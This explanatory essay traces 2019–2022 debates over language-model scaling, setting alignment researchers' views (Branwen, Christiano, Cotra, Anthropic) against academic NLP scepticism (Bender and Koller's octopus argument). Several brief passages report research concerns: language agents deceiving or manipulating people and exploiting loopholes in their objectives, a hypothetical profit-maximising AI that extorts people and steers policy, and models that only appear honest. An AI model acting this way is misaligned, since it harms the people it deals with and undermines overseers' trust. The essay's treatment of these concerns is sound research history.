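# Beliefs about scaling and the distance between academic AI and alignment researchers

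## Language models, scaling and the two research groups

Between 2019 and 2022, artificial intelligence researchers disagreed about how much they could achieve by making language models larger. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation while leaving the method largely unchanged. During those years, many alignment researchers, who work on making highly capable AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, came to think that scaling could produce general capability. General capability is competence across most intellectual tasks, including tasks the system wasn't specifically trained to do. A system with general capability at human level is called an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Many academic AI researchers doubted that scaling would produce general capability.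 The two groups also tended to prioritize different dangers, perhaps partly because they expected different things from the technology.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every piece that could come next. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. GPT-2, which the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced in February 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. After the words "The translation of 'cat' in French is", a good model gives "chat" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. To write text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical account of GPT-2, treat the probability of a whole text as the product of such predictions:

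p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

Radford and colleagues speculated that training a model to predict text would also teach it other skills, because ordinary text contains many accidental demonstrations of them. For example, some web pages quote a French sentence followed by its English translation. A model that can translate will predict such pages better than one that cannot, so training on prediction rewards learning to translate, even though nobody has labelled the pages as translation exercises.

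Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum and a probability of one hundredth adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

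Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and they are close to random when training starts. The training program feeds the network text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. This long first stage is called pre-training. The language researcher Samuel Bowman compares it to autocomplete in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). The amount of computation in pre-training is the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

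### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, OpenAI's next model and an example of scaling in practice. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but keeps the same design, except that some layers connect tokens in a different pattern.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
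| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Web text for training, after filtering | 40 GB | 570 GB, plus books, Wikipedia and other collections |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Perplexity on the Penn Treebank | 35.8 | 20.5 |

The 40 GB came from some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to with at least modest approval from other users. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and discarded most of it. The Penn Treebank, in the last row, is a collection of text that predates the modern internet, so it was unlikely to be in the models' training data. The fall in perplexity on it corresponds to a fall in loss from about 3.6 to 3.0. According to Bowman, training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation as training the original GPT of 2018, and the designs of the three models hardly differ.

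A pre-trained model continues text, and most users want something more specific from it. Fine-tuning is one way to get it: engineers go on training the model on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the public announcement of GPT-2, gives the case of training the model further on Amazon reviews, after which it can write a review for a chosen star rating and product category. The usual price is a fresh set of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. (Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens or weakens a model's behaviours according to people's judgements of its output.)

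Prompting does not change a model's parameters. The user writes a text whose natural continuation is the answer, sometimes starting with a few worked examples. Examples can improve accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone does not indicate that exactly one word is missing, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. When Brown and colleagues put several completed fill-in-the-blank sentences before each question, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% to 86%.

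People were struck by GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which GPT-2 had shown only slightly. Arithmetic shows clearly how this ability depended on size. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions right about half the time, and the full model got all of them right. The full model also got 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about 10% of five-digit ones. Memorisation explains little of this, since the researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The paper gave support to sceptics as well as optimists, because the full model did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, and no version could spell a word backwards.

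### Alignment researchers and academic AI

"Academic AI" here means researchers who publish mainly in peer-reviewed AI venues, especially in language processing, vision and AI ethics, including some who work for companies. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives a usable count of the language researchers. Its survey population was the 6,323 people with at least two papers in three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for natural language processing (NLP). Of the 327 who answered, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry.

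These sources give no comparable count of alignment researchers, who worked in company laboratories, universities and non-profit organisations and often published on the web, including on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. Their questions include how to specify an objective that stays safe when a capable system pursues it hard, how to make sure that training has instilled that objective, and how to notice a failure inside a network that nobody can interpret. They belong to a wider community worried about AI risk, which also includes philosophers and economists. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, counted more than $200 million in grants to this community from the foundation Open Philanthropy alone, and noted that concern about risk was the stated motive for a good part of the work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

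Some people belonged to both groups. The GPT-3 paper lists Jared Kaplan under both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, and in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on using a language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the standard AI textbooks with Peter Norvig, had long worked on how to control advanced systems. Bowman taught at New York University, published in the main NLP venues and helped run the 2022 survey. He developed his 2021 paper in conversation with the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, among others, and with contributors to the Alignment Forum. Publication venues also overlapped, since the GPT-3 paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest academic conferences on machine learning.

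Even so, Bowman wrote that there had been "little interaction" between the people working on long-term AI risk and those working on NLP. He made the remark in a paper arguing mainly that NLP researchers understate what their systems can do, in a version that cites work from as late as 2022. He found the lack of contact strange because the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had led risk researchers to turn their attention to language models, which NLP researchers study. Nobody had measured the contact, so this is his impression, but it carries some weight because he was one of the few people in regular touch with both groups.

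### Four claims that go under one name

"Believing in scaling" can mean expecting loss to keep falling as models grow, expecting useful abilities to follow, or expecting existing methods to suffice for general capability once models are large enough. It can also mean thinking that scaling deserves the field's money and people. Someone may well hold one of these beliefs and reject another.

Falling loss is the narrowest of the four, and the GPT-3 results supported it. Loss kept falling as computation increased, along the line that earlier fitted formulas had predicted. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, not which skills it will have. Bowman notes that researchers could forecast a future model's loss quite precisely and still be largely unable to tell when it would be able to do a particular task. Enthusiasts granted this too. The essayist Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling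 Hypothesis*, expected loss to fall a good deal further but left open what each further drop would be worth in practice.

Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, whom Brown and colleagues quote, most clearly doubted that better prediction would lead to useful ability. They noted that doubling model size had improved results on LAMBADA by only 1.5%, and concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". They did not deny that larger models did better, but they thought the gains were too small. Because their example concerns a test score, their position is close to accepting the claim about loss and rejecting the claim about abilities, but does not match it exactly. GPT-3 then beat the previous LAMBADA record by eight percentage points without any examples in its prompt.

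Others were impressed by the new abilities but still thought something was missing. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, records that participants found it remarkable to get such abilities merely from more parameters and data, and that several expected the trend to continue. But Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, wrote that scaling pure prediction "is likely to hit limits". They pointed out that their training objective gives every token the same weight, whether it matters or not. They suggested that a useful assistant might have to take actions towards a goal rather than only make predictions. They also noted that their model had no grounding, the connection of words to perception, action or the things they refer to. They proposed adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and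 images.

Branwen went further and defended what he called the scaling hypothesis, the idea that intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning procedures applied to varied experience on a sufficiently large scale. His view is closer to that of OpenAI's researchers than it looks, since "varied experience" can include more than text. Whether a model that also learns from images and human feedback still counts as "existing methods, scaled up" depends partly on how the phrase is defined, and people who argued about scaling did not always settle that first.

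A person's view of what scaling can do does not settle whether they think it should get more resources. Someone who believes that existing methods are enough for general capability, and that such systems would be dangerous, has a reason to spend effort elsewhere. Bowman argues along these lines that, so far as the worries about catastrophic risk are valid, NLP should favour interpretability, control and evaluation over scaling, and press for better oversight of large projects. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, doubted that pure prediction would be enough but still called further scaling promising.

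### Chronology, March 2019 to June 2022

- **March 2019:** Rich Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, publishes the essay "The Bitter Lesson", on general methods that exploit computation.
- **May 2019:** OpenAI releases a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, the second step of a staged release.
- **January 2020:** Jared Kaplan and colleagues publish "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models".
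- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
- **2020:** Gwern Branwen publishes "The Scaling Hypothesis" in response to GPT-3.
- **July 2020:** Emily Bender and Alexander Koller present "Climbing towards NLU", on form and meaning, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.
- **March 2021:** Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors present "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.
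- **August 2021:** Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford publish their report on "foundation models".
- **October 2021:** Samuel Bowman posts the first version of his paper on underclaiming.
- **December 2021:** Amanda Askell and colleagues publish "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment".
- **March 2022:** Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind publish revised scaling formulas.
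- **April 2022:** Google researchers describe PaLM, a language model larger than GPT-3.
- **May to June 2022:** Michael and colleagues survey NLP researchers on scaling, AGI and ethics.

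## Why many alignment researchers accepted the scaling hypothesis

Some alignment researchers took scaling seriously because they found an argument about prediction convincing, which Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay on GPT-3 makes most fully. Others thought only that there was a fair chance existing methods would lead to general capability, which was enough reason to work on those methods. By 2021, that increasingly meant working on language models.

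### What prediction requires

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen begins with what a network must learn to predict text well. He measures loss, or error, in bits per character. A model that gives the correct character a probability of one half has a loss of one bit on that character. A model that has learned nothing gives equal probability to 256 possible symbols, so its loss is eight bits on every character. He offers the following figures as rough illustrations.

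| What the model has learned | Error in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How often letters and spaces occur | about 5 |
| Words, spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to appear together | just under 3 |
| How to write single sentences that make sense | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| (People doing the same task) | about 0.7 |

Most of a language model's improvement comes early, from learning spelling and common phrases. The mistakes that remain are rare, and each one barely affects the average error. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that hasn't learned which pronouns go with which names has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of error. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that raises the average by only about 0.014 bits, although any human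 reader would notice the mistake. Losing track of whether a character is alive adds far less to the average.

Branwen infers that the last fractions of a bit contain most of what people mean by intelligence. A model needs to represent some of the physics to predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze rather than melt, and some of a schemer's motives to predict what he will say next at a dinner party. Branwen asks how anyone could say that a model did not understand if it could predict every text as well as a person can.

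This argument shows what a model would have to know if its error fell that far, but not that training will reduce the error that much. Branwen raised the objection himself and wrote that the argument "never struck me as convincing". Training might need more text than exists, or the network might keep absorbing facts and turns of phrase without ever learning to reason. He changed his mind because of GPT-3 and an account of why a large network might stop memorising.

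### Memorising and adding

A network can learn addition by storing sums in a kind of table or by learning the procedure. Branwen guesses that the procedure takes up as much of the network as a table of some tens of thousands of sums. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, so a table of those sums would be smaller than the procedure. For three-digit numbers there are 810,000, and for five-digit numbers 8.1 billion. Tables of those sums would be larger than the procedure, which stays the same size however long the numbers get.

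The web contains sums of all lengths, many of them implicit in other text. A small model with little data does best by memorising them, but a large model with varied data eventually predicts better by using the procedure for addition. Branwen pictures a large network as many small sub-models competing to explain the data. Those that store examples dominate early in training, then give way to those that hold general rules, perhaps quite suddenly. He called this his best guess about questions that researchers were still debating. It fits a result from video games, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

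GPT-3's arithmetic is harder to interpret. It succeeded on three-digit additions that it had hardly ever seen, which suggests it had more than a memorized table, but a system that had learned the whole procedure should not fail on most five-digit additions. Branwen blames the tokens, which split long numbers into awkward pieces, and reports that writing the numbers with commas markedly improved the five-digit results. That would explain some of the failures, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-3 had learned addition or only something that works for short numbers.

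### Unplanned abilities at a low price

Branwen gave even more weight to the fact that nobody had designed GPT-3 to pick up tasks from examples in its prompt. Its architecture dated from early 2018. Many researchers expected such an ability to require a specialized design, but GPT-3 seemed to have gained it through size. He saw the same pattern in image recognition, robotics and game playing, and concluded that larger networks trained on harder and more varied problems tend to become more stable, then more general, then better at learning new tasks.

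Branwen also thought the experiment had been cheap. He estimated that GPT-3's computation cost about $5 million and was only twice the amount OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1946 dollars, or some $28 billion today. Branwen estimated that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would cost at most about a hundredth of that. Any large government or company could afford such a model, which bears on how soon somebody might try to build one but not on how capable it would be. In a footnote that he called irresponsible, Branwen extended the curve to human-level prediction and got about 2.2 million times the computation of GPT-3. That would have cost around $10 trillion in 2020 and perhaps $1 billion by 2038, if the price of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months.

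Branwen had been sceptical about scaling since he first took an interest in AI in 2004, and he had not expected GPT-3 to do so well. He had read the results of earlier large models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, as a sign that the gains were starting to fade, and had thought that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its loss was still falling in line with the earlier trend. His change of mind is better evidence than the enthusiasm of someone who had always believed in scaling, because he had expected a specific result and turned out to be wrong.

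One more point on a curve supports much less than the full hypothesis, and Branwen acknowledged this. He said he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, where the new abilities would appear, or who knew what a larger model would learn. The blogger nostalgebraist, who wrote for much the same readers, found the GPT-3 paper disappointing.

### Branwen's charge against AI researchers

Branwen also used the essay to attack AI researchers. He wrote that they had no coherent model of how progress happens, did not learn from failed predictions, and cared mostly about staying respectable. He called their comments on AI risk "meaningless" because they would say the same things in public whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

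The logic is sound if the premise is. Let H be the scaling hypothesis and S a researcher's reassuring statement. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | S) / P(not H | S) = [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

If the researcher is equally likely to say S either way, the first fraction on the right equals 1, and hearing S should not change anyone's odds. The argument therefore depends on whether researchers would have said the same thing either way. Branwen supports the claim that they would have with his impressions of Twitter and of expert commentary since 2014. He cites no survey and does not systematically compare what people said before and after GPT-3.

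Some evidence counts against Branwen's charge. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues doubted scaling because of a small gain on the LAMBADA test. A large gain would have given them less reason for doubt, so their statement was informative, and GPT-3's later score was evidence against it. Their claim was about capability, whereas Branwen's charge concerns risk. But Samuel Bowman addressed catastrophic risk in 2021, partly because of recent progress in language models.

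The charge also depends on reading every comment about risk as a comment about scaling. A researcher who warns that a language model produces racist text would indeed say so whether or not scaling works. Her warning therefore isn't evidence about scaling, but it may still be true and important. The same test applies to pessimists. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, feared catastrophe long before language models worked, so their alarm wasn't evidence for scaling either.

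Branwen was harsh about the laboratories as well. In 2020 he thought that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in scaling as OpenAI did, and he noted that five months after GPT-3 nobody had trained a comparable model. By 2022, with PaLM and DeepMind's revised scaling formulas published, he judged that both had moved enormously towards scaling. People who he had said lacked the vision had responded to evidence within about two years. His charge is fair against anyone who dismissed the danger on the grounds that brute force could not work, saw brute force work, and went on dismissing the danger without a new reason. He did not show that this described most of the field. (In October 2025 he returned to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start a race to much larger models that also learn from images and video, and added the note "Roughly, yes".)

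### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano had reached a practical conclusion in November 2016, more than two years before GPT-2, with far less confidence in scaling. He was then finishing a doctorate in learning theory. By "prosaic AGI" he meant a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build one at more than 10%. He gave language models no special role in his argument because he expected such a system to learn by reinforcement.

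He worried that reinforcement learning relies on rewards that a program can calculate, and nobody knew how to calculate "what people want". He imagined a business run entirely by software and trained to maximise profit. While it is weak, its shareholders and the law can keep it in check. A much more capable one might sell cheaper goods, but also extort people and steer government policy because doing so is profitable. If people agreed to restrain such systems, they would always be tempted to break the agreement.

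Christiano then argued that a modest probability was enough to act on. Researchers could already write down code that might, with enough computing power, become a prosaic AGI, so they had something definite to study. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as if it comes later, because returns diminish as more people work on the problem. And he thought AI that came so soon was much more likely to be prosaic. If the early case has only a one-in-ten chance, its weight is 0.1 × 10 = 1, slightly more than the 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for all the later cases together.

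The factor of ten was a guess, and the result would change if nobody could do useful work on the early case. Some researchers at MIRI held roughly that view. They thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that nobody had come close to proving that alignment was infeasible. He added that a proof would be extremely valuable, because people would then know they had to prevent catastrophe through coordination rather than technical means.

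Christiano acted on the argument by going to OpenAI after his doctorate in 2017. He came to run its language model alignment team and later moved to the Alignment Research Center, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he is more hopeful than MIRI that systems resembling current ones can be aligned, partly because many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a century or provably impossible. He did not change his mind about the central difficulty. When a reader challenged the 2016 argument years later, he replied that he still didn't think anyone knew how to pick rewards that would implement human wishes.

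### Biological anchors

Christiano gave a probability based on judgement, whereas Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate one. In 2020 she circulated a long draft forecast of "transformative AI", by which she meant AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), she discussed her model's structure and how its estimates should affect what people do.

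The model has four parts: the computation that training a transformative system would have required in 2020, the improvement in algorithms since then, the price of computation, and the amount somebody is willing to spend. For any year t, in simplified form,

required computation(t) = required computation(2020) / gain from better algorithms since 2020

affordable computation(t) = spending(t) × computation per dollar(t)

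The forecast for that year is the probability that the affordable amount is at least as large as the required amount.

The first part is the hardest to estimate, and it gives the method its name. Cotra used biology to set a range. The low end is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the high end is all the computation that nervous systems performed in the course of evolution. Other estimates fall in between, based on the information in the human genome and on training a neural network of roughly the brain's power. The neural network estimates depend on how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. Training takes fairly little computation if that time is a second, and an enormous amount if it is years. According to the research group Epoch AI, Cotra put 90% of her probability on these anchors together and 10% on the possibility that all of them were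 much too low.

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) relies on the scaling hypothesis in the first part of its calculation, which assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train transformative AI with roughly the ideas of 2020. It does not assume that the amount was small or that anyone would soon be able to afford it. One reviewer argued that even a sceptic could use the framework, since someone who thinks that data is the real obstacle can put most of the probability on very large computation requirements and get later dates. The reviewer compared the framework to a climate model, as opposed to a line drawn through past temperatures. Cotra was more cautious, warning that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asking people not to share the main graphs on social media.

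*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Cotra's median had moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and took more seriously the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough. Progress had also been faster than she expected.

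Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with being right about scaling and close on both spending and the price of computation. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she assumed to be about 30% a year and the retrospective puts at 200%. Over ten years, the first rate cuts the computation needed to train a model to a given result by a factor of about 14, and the second by a factor of about 59,000. Cotra had written in the draft that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. According to the retrospective, a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible, and current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, excluding those of people who expect the present approach to fail.

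This is mixed evidence for the scaling hypothesis. Large budgets and large computers mattered about as much as Cotra had thought, but the methods did not stay "largely unchanged", and much of the speed came from getting more out of each unit of computation.

### Language models as the object of study

Alignment researchers had mostly imagined other kinds of machine. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five practical research problems about accidents, such as how to stop a system from causing side effects or exploiting a flaw in its reward. A typical example was a cleaning robot. They paid little attention to systems that only talk or recommend, because they thought such systems could do relatively little harm.

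*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, defined a language agent as a learning system that can act only by producing text. It argued that such an agent can still deceive or manipulate people, or find a loophole in a badly chosen objective, even when its designers meant no harm. The paper gave several reasons to study language agents first: they have fewer ways to take control of their surroundings, which should make them safer to practise on; they may be able to explain themselves in words; and companies can release software faster than robots.

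Kenton and colleagues included scaling among these reasons, but cautiously. They wrote that, given the rapid improvement in language systems, "we might estimate" that capable language agents would arrive earlier than people had thought. They did not say that scaling leads to general capability. Older work on question-answering machines had assumed a system at least as intelligent as a human, and they dropped that assumption so that they could discuss the models of 2021 and hypothetical later ones together. Someone who doubted the scaling hypothesis could accept nearly everything in the paper, including its list of harms.

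In March 2021 Cotra proposed a research programme along similar lines. She thought GPT-3's training data probably contained enough about illness for it to give better advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate those strangers instead. She wanted to find out how people can get a model to use the information it has learned when they have less of it themselves. In one design, researchers first train a coding model with feedback from expert programmers, then look for a way for people who cannot program to train one equally well. Making the model larger did not count as part of the work. The programme would be good practice if scaling continued, and useful with existing models if it stopped.

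Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) were the most explicit about turning to large language models, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They worked at Anthropic, a new AI company, and included Tom Brown, Ben Mann and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on GPT-3, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had led the work on the 2016 list of problems. They wrote that anyone who can address a problem directly needs "a good excuse for not doing so". The old excuse was that no general, highly capable system existed to experiment on, but they thought large language models had removed that excuse. They set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless.

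Because they believed in scaling, some alignment researchers tested each technique on a series of models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and looked at the trend. The simplest technique was a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. The prompt improved the models' ability to choose the better of two replies, and it helped the larger models more. It also made small models worse at other tasks, such as writing code, but large models performed almost as well as without it.

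They then compared two ways of training on human judgements: imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy good answers, and preference modelling, in which it learns to score better answers above worse ones. These scores can later serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Preference modelling did much better on tasks with many grades of quality, such as summarisation, and its lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods did about equally well on tasks with only a right and a wrong answer, such as whether code passes its tests.

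If these trends continued, larger models would be easier to align, at least by these measures. But Askell and colleagues cautioned that a prompt might teach a model only to appear honest, for instance by implying that it can book a flight. They shared the concern that extremely capable systems might pose a different kind of problem, but argued for starting with the available ones anyway. They thought persistent failure would also be informative, and would support "more cautious norms around scaling up". So they could justify the work without being sure that scaling would produce general capability, although they thought the work mattered more if the field kept progressing so fast.

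Anthropic researchers continued this work in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where they called the earlier paper "step zero" and the new one step one. They thought they had barely begun on honesty. The trained models' gender biases still closely tracked the underlying language models' biases, and the researchers worried that their techniques might align a model only "on the surface".

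## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, who works on language technology at Saarland University, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) in 2020 that a model which has only ever seen text has had no chance to learn what the text is about. Their argument doesn't depend on how good the model's predictions are, so it is also an answer to Gwern Branwen's question of how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicts every text as well as a person can. They were objecting to researchers and companies who wrote that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, "understands" sentences or the intent behind a search. They thought such models were useful, and said that a system with real understanding might well include one.

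### Form, meaning and communicative intent

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything about language that one can observe, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. People talk for a purpose: to tell someone something, to get something done, or simply to be sociable. This purpose is the communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

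M ⊆ E × I

A pair (e, i) belongs to M if a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding is the process of recovering i from e.

Expressions also have a standing meaning, the part that stays the same in every context. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener starts from the standing meaning of the words and uses what she knows about the situation to work out that he wants her hand inside her coat. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the terms linguistic meaning and speaker meaning for this distinction, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. Both kinds connect words to something outside language, which need not be physical, since people also talk about bank accounts and imaginary worlds.

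The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on predicting strings of text, which are form.
3. Strings of text do not carry enough information for a learner to work out what they connect to.

Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. The first two premises are definitions, so most of the dispute is about whether text carries enough information.

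Bender and Koller support their view partly with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up the sound distinctions of Mandarin after brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin broadcasts. Toddlers learned a word from an adult who was looking at the same object as they were, but did not learn it from a voice behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which can train on far more language. GPT-3 trained on some 300 billion tokens, while an American child hears between 10 and 50 million words by the age of five. A method that fails with the amount of language a child hears might work with thousands of times as much.

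### The octopus test

The best-known part of the paper is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They find telegraphs and use them to chat through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't visit or see the islands, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns. In time he learns to predict accurately how B will answer A, and he notices that some words appear in similar contexts and can replace one another. But he has never seen the things A and B talk about, so he wouldn't recognize a coconut if he saw one.

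Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A as if he were B. He may well fool her as long as they exchange small talk, which mainly has a social function and only needs to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he cannot build it. But he remembers that B used to reply "Cool idea, great job!" to messages with similar words, so he sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes the reply came from a person who had thought about the catapult. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and here he would fail the test.

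Bender and Koller argue that more eavesdropping would not help O. People keep forming new intents about a changing world, so he would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner without access to meaning can only memorise. Branwen tried to show how a learner could do more than that by describing how a large network moves from storing sums to learning addition. If O could find general rules behind the messages, he would not need to memorise every pair.

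Bender and Koller also give two shorter examples. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on the website GitHub, without seeing a program run, and then has to execute a program. In the other, it trains on English text and a set of photographs, with nothing to link them, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous. Their point is that the tests are ridiculous because the training data lacks the information the task needs.

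### What the paper predicted

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions perfectly by following a rule book. Searle argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese. Bender and Koller went further and argued that a system trained only on form couldn't give such answers indefinitely and would "fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This is a claim about behaviour, but it's hard to check because they didn't say which test, and a model that has passed every test so far might still fail the next one.

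The appendices are easier to check. In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a prompt in which a man called Robinson, armed only with sticks, is running from a bear and asks a survivalist for help. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, he tells Robinson to place the sticks over his head, which will stop his heart and take away his fear. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 wrote such things because it did not know what the words meant.

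They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Its continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and one had no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

That prediction failed almost at once. Bender and Koller had defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, which includes GPT-3. Its good results in addition came out in May 2020, some weeks before they presented their paper. Branwen also tried their prompts on GPT-3, and it got the sums right, although they had predicted that no pure language model could complete the sentence. A correct answer to three plus five shows little about understanding, because a model could remember it, but memory explains little of GPT-3's success with longer sums.

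The results for the bear prompt are harder to judge. With some coaxing, Branwen got sensible-sounding advice out of GPT-3. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael (2020) objected that the training text almost certainly contained official advice about bears, whereas B is supposed to invent a response to a new situation. He also argued that a partner who needs so much coaxing is not much help in an emergency. Current chatbots need no coaxing for either prompt, but they are weak evidence against Bender and Koller because companies train them further on people's judgements and often on images, so they aren't pure language models.

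### How much text can teach

Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, wrote the most careful early reply, drawing on the online discussion at the conference. He thought the GPT-2 experiments were unfair. The octopus practises replying as B would, which is also what he is tested on. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with a man shouting about a bear may well be a joke. In another experiment, researchers gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a ___", and its first two guesses were "robin" and "bird". BERT may not have understood the "not", or it may have understood it but not been trained to prefer true sentences, since predicting words is a different task from telling the truth. People often write about what is unusual or false, so "pigs fly" may well be more common in print than "pigs walk".

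Michael then asked how much the octopus is missing. Suppose O has learned where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, but does not know what any of these scales refers to. He swims to the surface, and A shows him what "light", "warm" and "vivid" mean, along with their opposites. He can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown him lavender. Michael thought O must have learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender had allowed for something like this in the conference chat, where she said that a learner with "a toe hold somewhere" could in principle use the structure of language to get a long way.

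This changes the claim considerably, because the part of meaning that text alone fails to supply could be small. Bender and Koller's Java example suggests that text may even supply some of that part. Published code contains unit tests, short checks in which a programmer states what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a model might learn from these if its developer equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they counted this as partial grounding. Michael replied that no special equipment is necessary. If the text so far is `assertEquals(f(x),` the best way to predict what comes next is to work out f(x). The same is true of arithmetic, because web pages contain sums with their answers. If that counts as grounding, ordinary text is partly grounded, and the argument applies to far fewer real models than it seemed to.

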